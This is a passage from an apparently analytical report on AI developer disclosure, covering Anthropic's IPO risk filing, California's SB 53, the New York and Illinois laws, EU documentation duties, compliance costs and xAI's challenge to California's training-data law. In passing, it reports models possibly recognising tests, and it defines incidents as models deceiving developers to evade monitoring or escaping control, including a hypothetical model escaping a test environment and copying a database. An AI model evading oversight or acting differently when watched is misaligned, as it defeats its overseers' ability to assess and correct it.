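Shareholders of a listed company can also propose that it publish a report, for instance on the risks of its AI, and put the proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Such votes are usually advisory, and at some developers the founders can defeat any proposal on their own. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a single special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. If the founders opposed a proposal there and it still won 20% of all votes, it would have won about 40% of the votes they don't control. A low vote share at a founder-controlled company can therefore hide substantial demand for information among other shareholders.

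### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a securities document called an S-1. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June 2026. Reporters saw a draft in September, and the public version followed on 26 October.

The public version of Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Wang and Soni (2026) counted roughly 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business in the September draft, and about 38 pages on risks in the filing of SpaceX, which owns xAI (*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

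Page counts are poor evidence of candour. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who specialises in stock market listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Warning of a risk can also help a company defend itself if investors later sue. Grossman made this point as part of his case against broad disclosure duties.

Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought it played down the danger considerably. In his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats making models behave as intended mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. News coverage gave nearly the opposite impression, with headlines about threats to humanity. Both accounts can be accurate, since a document can list hundreds of risks and still give little weight to the worst one.

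Some of the admissions would be useful to an investor. Anthropic wrote in the draft that its models' possible awareness of being tested was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also warned that new abilities may be discovered only after release, which could force it to withdraw or retrain a model at significant expense. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that the company described its release decisions as judgement calls and could not guarantee that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict.

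These passages connect safety to money. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research also connected the two, arguing in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that the more immediate question for investors was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow.

Anthropic also warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even a rival's, could bring a public backlash and regulation that would harm its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If that is right, a developer gains something when its published findings help a competitor avoid an accident. The gain is surely smaller than the benefit to the rest of the world, but it is more than the zero assumed by the simple theory.

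According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company spent on safety research. Investors would need that figure to judge its safety strategy. Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and admitted that the returns were unclear, but wrote that it believed "the market will reward it". Earlier in September it had announced, outside the filing, that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. Although a single week's computing is not a budget, investors learned more from this voluntary announcement than from the draft prospectus.

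It is hard to tell how investors valued these disclosures. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice the $965 billion of its last private funding round, so the warnings evidently didn't make the company expect a low price. But its revenue was growing so fast that the valuation wouldn't reveal a modest penalty for alarming disclosures or a modest reward for honest ones. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. The rating is no better a test, because the company has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to its computing suppliers, which would worry lenders however open it was about safety.

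A comparable document from a rival would help. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but by the end of September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signalled that it would not go ahead.

Anthropic's share price should eventually provide better evidence, since the company sells little besides its models and publishes a long report with each major release. If a good report moved its shares by 1%, researchers would need about 35 such reports to detect the effect under the same assumptions. At one a month, that would take almost three years, and researchers would still have to separate each report's effect from that of the model it describes.

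## What must developers publish by law, and what does compliance cost?

The largest AI developers now have to publish some information whether or not customers and investors reward it. Since January 2026, California has required them to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The European Union also makes developers document their models, but most of the documentation goes to a regulator and to other companies. Anthropic and OpenAI already published much of what California requires, so complying probably costs them little extra.

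### Which developers does SB 53 cover?

California's law, SB 53, replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts to design a policy. The group reported in June 2025, and SB 53 followed its advice with what the analysis calls a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is about 170 times the computation that AI21 Labs disclosed for its 2024 model. A startup that adapts another company's frontier model doesn't appear to qualify, because the definition refers to the computing power that the developer itself used or intends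 to use.

Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would therefore be exempt from most of these duties. Anthropic's proposed federal law would cover such a laboratory, because it would apply to developers of very large models with either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget of more than $1 billion (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

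SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
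- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law doesn't count stock market losses, or harm from information that a model repeats from public sources, as damage. It therefore doesn't require developers to report on bias, wrong answers or reliability at office work, which matter more to most customers.

### What does SB 53 require them to publish?

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow when a model crosses one, and the use of outside evaluators. The ten subjects also include how the company protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents, makes sure that staff follow the rules, and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year.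 If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for any of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, or could drop a promise by publishing an updated policy. This is a fair reading of the statute, but the company would have to justify the change publicly, and competitors, journalists and employees would see what it had dropped.

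The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

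A developer can meet these requirements with a few pages. It doesn't have to publish benchmark scores, training data (a separate law, AB 2013, covers that), computing power or energy use. A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required items, so Anthropic can comply with a small part of a document it would have written anyway. The law encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice but doesn't require it.

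The duty applies when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to others. Internal use doesn't count, and neither does giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

### What do developers tell only the state?

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months unless it informs the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule". The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

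All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. These reports are exempt from public records requests too. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual summary that doesn't identify companies.

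SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model escaped from a test environment and copied another company's customer database, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it if nobody was hurt, the damage was under $1 billion and the model didn't deceive its developer.

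If California wants early warning of accidents, it needs to hear about minor ones, and most of those fall outside the definition.

### Redactions, false statements and fines

A developer may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The developer initially decides what counts as a trade secret, and nobody has to approve the redactions before publication.

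SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

Fines depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for them. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. A public lawsuit by the state could hurt the company much more by taking up its lawyers' time and damaging its reputation.

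Smaller frontier developers must also publish the seven basic items and report incidents, but the act's civil fines apply only to large developers. If an employee responsible for handling critical safety risks reports a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities, a developer of either size may not punish them, and they can sue if it does.

### How do New York and Illinois differ?

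New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the New York legislature's version because it required companies to have reasonable safety protocols. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments as a condition of signing. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the amendments became law in March 2026 and brought the act into line with California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the scope of the two laws as largely identical.

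Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires a similar framework and a similar report on each new model. The table lists the main differences.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement to a new state office | Disclosure statement to the emergency management agency |
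| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The audit is the largest addition. It covers both a developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report, says the state will also charge large developers fees in proportion to the cost of running the scheme.

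Illinois and California differ less in their whistleblower rules than Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests. It describes Illinois as going beyond California by requiring an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates to the reporting employee and quarterly summaries for directors, but California's SB 53 already requires all of these from large developers.

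A company that operates in all three states would probably adopt the strictest version of each rule. For example, it could use one process everywhere to report incidents within 72 hours. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests the state laws could together become a "de facto" national standard. Congress hasn't passed one of its own, although several bills were under discussion in November 2026.

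### What does the EU require, and who sees it?

The EU's AI Act covers many more models than SB 53. It applies to "general-purpose" models, meaning those that can do a wide range of tasks, and the European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations as a rough minimum. AI21's 2024 model would exceed that but falls far short of California's threshold. Above 10²⁵ operations, the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties. Neither EU threshold depends on the developer's revenue.

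Providers of general-purpose models have had four basic duties since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to "downstream" companies that build the model into their own products, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of many open models are exempt from the first two unless the model poses systemic risk. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

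The Commission also published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, which gives companies a recognised way to show they meet these duties. Its Model Documentation Form puts the information for regulators and downstream companies into one document and marks who is entitled to each item. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gets its part on request and must keep trade secrets confidential.

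| Information | The public | Downstream companies | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data | Yes | Yes, as it is public | Yes, as it is public |
| Intended uses, acceptable use policy and licence | Not required | Yes | On request |
| Technical requirements for building the model into a product | Not required | Yes | On request |
| Architecture and size | Not required | Yes, with less detail on size | On request |
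| Where training data came from and how the developer prepared it | Only through the summary | General description | More detail, on request |
| Computing power and energy used in training | Not required | Not required | On request |
| Safety framework and risk report, for models with systemic risk | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | Only what is public | Yes |

This arrangement addresses some of the largest gaps identified in the Foundation Model Transparency Index without making the information public. Anthropic and OpenAI earned no points on the index for computing power and energy, but the AI Office can ask for information on both. Outsiders still can't compare the two companies on these subjects and must rely on the office to request the information and understand it.

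Downstream companies benefit more directly. Under the Code, a signatory must normally answer a customer's request for further information it needs within 14 days. A small European software company can therefore get facts it might otherwise lack the bargaining power to demand. The Code only encourages signatories to consider making this documentation public.

For models with systemic risk, signatories to the Code must write a safety framework and a report on each model, much as California requires, but they send the full versions to the AI Office. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Signatories must also describe how they intend the model to behave, a requirement Chan examined in a March 2026 policy brief for the research institute GovAI.

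Most large developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The number of fines will be a poor measure of how often the Commission uses these powers, since it may request and receive documents without the public hearing about it.

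### The G7's voluntary questionnaire

Companies can also report through the Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of large economies started in 2023. The process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire on how companies apply the code. The questions cover seven areas: identifying risks, managing risks and security, reporting on models, company governance, marking AI-generated content, safety research, and using AI for wider human benefit. The OECD publishes the answers on its website.

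*How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) covers the first 20 submissions, which came from large AI developers and companies in other parts of the industry. Many described adversarial testing, in which people or other AI systems try to make a model misbehave. Large technology companies tended to have more developed ways of assessing risks to society. Relatively few companies had tools, such as watermarks, that identify AI-generated content.

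The answers are more useful for learning which practices exist than for judging a particular model. They describe a company's general approach in its own words, nobody audits them, and the scheme doesn't fine companies for omissions. A customer comparing two models would learn more from their system cards. A company that has already written a safety framework can complete much of the questionnaire by copying and shortening existing text, which keeps compliance costs low but also limits how much readers learn.

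### Why do Anthropic and OpenAI have two safety policies?

Anthropic responded to the new laws by writing a Frontier Compliance Framework and keeping its older Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also has a compliance framework alongside its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Having separate documents affects which of the companies' promises the state can enforce.

SB 53 penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If the compliance document is the framework, breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is not automatically a violation. For example, if the voluntary policy promises two rounds of testing for biological risks and the compliance framework promises one, a company that runs only one round has broken its promise but may still have complied with the law. The company can also change the voluntary policy without the public justification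 that SB 53 requires within 30 days.

The voluntary policy still matters legally despite the separation. The ban on false statements covers any material claim a developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever the claim appears. A company could therefore violate the law by announcing that it had run both rounds of tests when it had run only one. The state might also argue that the voluntary policy is itself a frontier AI framework, since the statute defines the term broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks.

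There is a good argument for having two documents. If a company could be fined for missing any target in its safety policy, its lawyers would want to remove the ambitious ones. A separate voluntary policy lets safety staff set goals they may not reach, or try a new kind of test before they are sure it works. But it makes it harder for outsiders to know how much to trust a promise. A promise to run a test is more convincing when breaking it is illegal, and readers have to compare the two documents line by line to find out which promises are enforceable.

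### How is California putting the law into practice?

California passed SB 53 before it had everything it needed to administer the law. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official system for reporting incidents and was offering contact details on its website instead. The guide also points out that SB 53 doesn't define "discover", although the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident runs from its discovery. If an engineer notices strange behaviour on Monday and a committee takes three weeks to decide that it was a critical safety incident, the report could be about a week late or not due for another 15 days, depending on which event counts as discovery.

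Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, identify other decisions California still has to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They see the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy and call it a "critical first step". They also want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

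The Carnegie report is well informed about the law, but two of Singer's co-authors have since joined organizations that the law affects. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar moved to Anthropic, and Michael Chen moved to the state office that receives the incident reports.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also supports the basic approach. His *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Bailey and the Carnegie writers agree on where to start, which makes the publishing duties more likely to last even if lawmakers disagree about what to add.

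California may soon require developers to report more. In November 2026 a panel of four experts convened by Governor Newsom proposed cutting the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents to 48 hours and requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and wants the state to set standards for safety and transparency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the proposals as the next steps towards mandatory safety standards. Many of these recommendations would take effect only if legislators turned them into law.

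### What does compliance cost?

The cost of complying with a reporting law depends partly on which tests the developer would have run without it. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon requires specialists, computing time and sometimes laboratory work. If the developer would have run the test anyway, the law adds only the cost of writing up, checking and publishing the result.

The main reason to expect low costs is that developers may already have the information they must publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Newsom convened, draws on the history of the tobacco and oil industries, where companies had evidence of harm long before the public did. If AI developers likewise hold such information about their models, a duty to share it should cost much less than a duty to discover it. SB 53's findings support this for the largest companies,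 since the legislature noted that publishing frontier AI frameworks was already standard practice among major developers. But the argument is weaker for a company that has never tested its models, and it leaves out the harm that publication can do to a company.

There are few monetary estimates of compliance costs, and the best-known official one is for a different kind of duty. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for an average "high-risk" system, such as software that sorts job applications, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The system itself was assumed to cost about €170,000. The study behind these figures broke the requirements into tasks, estimated the hours each would take, and multiplied them by an hourly wage. The method is good, but the figures can't sensibly be scaled up to a frontier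 developer, whose tests and documents are much larger.

Staff time is easier to guess for the simplest duties. The Hugging Face employee who wrote model cards for the download experiment spent about 40 minutes on each. Preparing the seven items that SB 53 requires a small frontier developer to publish probably takes no longer, apart from any review by lawyers.

Suppose a large developer needs ten extra lawyers, writers and engineers to comply, at $400,000 each, or $4 million a year in total. That would be 0.8% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.008% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but compliance would still be a minor expense for the leading laboratories. It would be more noticeable for a company that had just crossed the threshold, which is an argument for phasing in the duties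 as revenue grows.

Industry groups have three main objections, one of which concerns duties that go beyond publishing. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, argues that compulsory audits would create "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". That argument doesn't apply to the publishing duties in SB 53, which let a company decide how it assesses its risks.

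Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* warns that different state and international rules raise the cost of compliance. They surely do to some extent, even when they require much the same thing, because lawyers have to compare definitions and staff have to file reports with several authorities. But the three state laws are now so similar that a company can reuse most of its work. The EU adds more cost because it requires information about training and energy that no state requires. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting, so even a developer that supports regulation apparently sees value in having fewer versions of it.

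The third concerns small companies. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, an organisation that lobbies for startups, argues that rules for the largest models also affect startups that build on them. The rules could raise the prices startups pay. If a developer with $5 billion in revenue spent $10 million on compliance and passed all of it on to customers, its prices would rise by 0.2%, and a startup that spent $100,000 a year on its models would pay $200 more. Startups may also have to spend time on paperwork. *United States*, Tam's guide to the new laws, advises businesses that use frontier models to review their contracts with developers for new safety and reporting obligations.

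The largest cost may be delay. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, each week spent finishing documents before release costs the company about $19 million in revenue, nearly five times the yearly staff bill in the example above. California reduces this risk by letting a developer publish its report on the day of release, without anyone's approval. Delay is a greater concern in Europe. Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues observe in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 GovAI report, that companies have sometimes released frontier models there late or not at all. Delays can have other causes, including privacy law, competition law and a shortage of computing power, so they should not all be attributed to the documentation rules. To learn what those rules cost, a developer should record how many days each release waited for them, because counting only salaries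 could miss most of the expense.

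## What can rivals, copyright owners and attackers learn from a disclosure?

Copyright owners have done more visible damage to developers with published information than rivals or attackers have. Several sued after reading in a paper or model card which datasets a company had used. Outsiders have also copied a detailed data recipe that a developer published. The summaries that California now requires contain much less detail, and no developer appears to have shown that one of them harmed it. The evidence on attackers comes mostly from experiments.

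The losses that rivals, copyright owners and attackers can cause by using a disclosure are called proprietary costs. These costs are easiest to study in training data, the subject large laboratories disclose least about.

### What must developers publish about their data?

AB 2013 applies to anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since January 2022, even free of charge. It has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It exempts only certain systems for security, aircraft and national defence. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve items, which are reproduced in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The table lists these items with a rough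 judgement of how useful a detailed answer would be to a rival and to a copyright owner.

| Item in the summary | Use to a rival | Use to a copyright owner |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Where to find the same data | Whether a source holds their work |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | Which data the developer finds useful | Little |
| Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | Scale of the effort | Little |
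| Types of data points | Gaps in the rival's own collection | Whether their kind of work is included |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | Little | An admission that protected works are there |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Whether someone sells such data | Whether permission may exist |
| Whether it includes personal information | Little | Little |
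| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | Little | Little |
| Any cleaning or processing, and why | Hints about methods | Possibly, whether copyright notices survived |
| When the developer collected the data | How fresh it is | Whether their work was available by then |
| When the developer first used it | The development timetable | When copying happened, which affects the deadline to sue |
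| Use of synthetic (machine-generated) data | How far the developer relies on it | Little |

The answers in a disclosure don't have to be detailed. *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025), by the law firm Weil, suggests in a template that a company could explain a dataset's purpose by writing that guitar sounds will help a system intended to create music.

The EU's training-data summary is meant partly to help copyright owners enforce their rights. Under the compulsory template that the European Commission published in July 2025, a developer must name the large public datasets it used, describe its web crawlers, and list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The template requires less detail about licensed private data, for which the developer mainly has to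 state that it has licences and what type of content they cover.

If a crawler collected text from a million domains, the EU rule would require the developer to list the 100,000 largest. A newspaper could probably find its own site on that list, but an illustrator with a small portfolio page probably couldn't. AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a list of domains. The EU rule therefore gives large publishers much better evidence, but it also gives rivals a partial map of the developer's web data. It protects the contents of private deals, which are harder to copy.

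### What do the published summaries give away?

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data, and gives the scale as "trillions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). According to Popular AI, the summary also dates the start of data collection to around 2018. A rival would already have known or guessed almost all of this. An author can learn from the summary only that OpenAI might have used her novel.

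xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, published its summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued to block the law. Popular AI describes similarly broad groups, including public internet data, material from third parties and data from users. xAI called this a high-level disclosure that didn't reveal its trade secrets.

Anthropic's summary is somewhat more specific than OpenAI's, but Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls both high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) likewise found that the two companies stopped well short of describing individual datasets in detail. The file Anthropic posted had "[DRAFT]" in its title, according to Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training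 data disclosure AI-generated?*, a blog post that relies on a detection tool for its claim that the disclosure is AI-generated. A company that expected the document to expose valuable secrets would probably have taken more care over it.

Rivals learn almost nothing from these summaries, and copyright owners learn little more. Popular AI suggests that an illustrator might find a dataset source and a collection period to investigate, but those details would not be evidence that Grok trained on a particular drawing.

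### Could a rival use a description of the data?

xAI's argument is that finding good data is expensive and copying the discovery is cheap. In its complaint, as PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports, the company claimed that if OpenAI discovered xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it, and vice versa.

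Naming a dataset could save rivals money. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 million testing each of 20 datasets and finds that two improve its model. A rival that learns the names of those two can skip testing the other 18 and save $36 million. If it learns only that the laboratory used "data from third parties", it saves nothing.

A detailed enough description of a training dataset can save competitors a lot of work. In February 2023, Meta's paper on LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, listed seven sources of text and the share that each contributed, such as 67% from the web archive Common Crawl and 4.5% from books. By April, a group led by the startup Together had used that description to build and release RedPajama, an imitation of the dataset with about 1.2 trillion tokens. Other companies then trained models on it. Meta had published the paper to help researchers, and it's hard to say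 whether the company lost any business as a result.

AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose the shares, and a company could probably comply without naming most of its datasets. xAI argued in its appeal that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. It hasn't publicly identified a dataset that would do this, but naming one would reveal what it wants to keep secret.

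Employees who leave a company can also take its training secrets with them. xAI sued OpenAI over information that former xAI employees had allegedly taken. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed the case because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. That case doesn't document a loss either, but a rival could learn far more from an engineer who remembers which datasets worked than from any of the published summaries.

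### Does AB 2013 take xAI's property?

xAI's lawsuit against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is the main test of whether a state can make AI developers describe their data. The company claims that the law takes its trade secrets without payment, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. xAI said its protections include confidentiality agreements, restricted access to its datasets, and alerts when someone opens or moves certain data. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can count as property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes property for public use. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, and AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets.

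xAI makes the property claim in two ways. The more ambitious is that the law amounts to outright seizure, like building a road across someone's land. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case in which that argument has succeeded for trade secrets. The more conventional claim is that the law is a regulation that damages the property so badly that the state should pay. For this a court weighs the economic harm to the company, the public purpose of the law, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested in it.

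One of xAI's better arguments is about timing. In *Monsanto*, a pesticide maker won protection only for data it had submitted to the government while the law promised confidentiality. xAI began collecting data in March and April 2023, and legislators didn't introduce AB 2013 until January 2024, so xAI can fairly claim that it had no specific warning when it built its first model. The argument is much weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which came out in 2025, after the governor had signed the law.

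Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would reveal a real secret. A developer with a new method for filtering data can disclose that it filters data without describing the method. He also argues that the public has good reasons to want the information. It could help outsiders judge whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, for example, or on outdated data.

Supporters of California's AB 2013 often compare it to an ingredient label, but ingredient lists can expose trade secrets. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to list each brand's additives in order of quantity, because the state could then publish the lists and destroy the companies' trade secrets. AB 2013 carries less of this risk, mainly because it requires less detail.

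In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement of California's AI training data law against xAI while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but said xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique, that their size differed meaningfully from competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It had also acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap.

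### Can the state make a company describe its data?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. How strictly a court examines a disclosure law depends largely on whether it treats the disclosure as commercial speech. Commercial speech includes advertising and much of what companies tell buyers about their products, and it gets less protection partly because its value lies in giving buyers accurate information. Courts choose among three tests when they review such laws.

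| Test | When it normally applies | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer*, the most lenient | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product or service | A reasonable link to a legitimate public interest, without an undue burden |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Other rules on commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
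| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that isn't commercial | It serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |

xAI wants strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive. It argued that California was trying to influence what its models say by going after the data behind them. Judge Bernal found nothing in the statute to support that, and noted that the language about biased data which xAI had quoted came from a labour federation that backed the bill. He concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model. Someone who wants medical answers, for instance, might want to know whether the developer used medical data.

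Bernal then applied the intermediate test, although he suggested that the law might also pass the lenient one. xAI had questioned whether the information had any value to consumers, and Bernal replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use it. He allowed that further evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the law was broader than necessary. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, but not a likelihood.

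The most important precedent supporting xAI is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which Musk's social media company won in 2024. A California law required large social networks to report to the state on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, misinformation and similar content. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that these reports probably weren't commercial speech because they made companies take positions on politically controversial subjects. The court also wrote that calling a law a transparency measure doesn't exempt it from strict scrutiny.

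AB 2013 requires developers to disclose less sensitive facts, such as the number of data points in a dataset, which is not a political opinion in the way that a definition of hate speech may well be. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that supports California in the appeal, even cites *X Corp.* because the court recognized that speech can be commercial without being an advertisement. But xAI can still use the case against any requirement that a developer explain why it chose particular data, if that choice reflects the developer's view about what its model should say.

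xAI's vagueness claim comes from the requirement that laws give people fair notice of their duties. The company asked whether it could name "the Internet" as a source or had to be as specific as "state and federal court websites". Bernal answered that a fairly precise list follows the phrase "high-level summary", and that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. He postponed other questions, such as whether the law covers all the data used in development or only training data.

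xAI's property claim is in some tension with its claim that the law doesn't inform consumers. If xAI can comply by naming "the Internet" as its source, it reveals hardly any secrets. If the state can demand every source by name, the property claim becomes much stronger, but so does California's argument that the law informs consumers. Accepting vaguer summaries would make it easier for California to show that they're harmless but harder to show that they're useful.

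### What happens next in the case?

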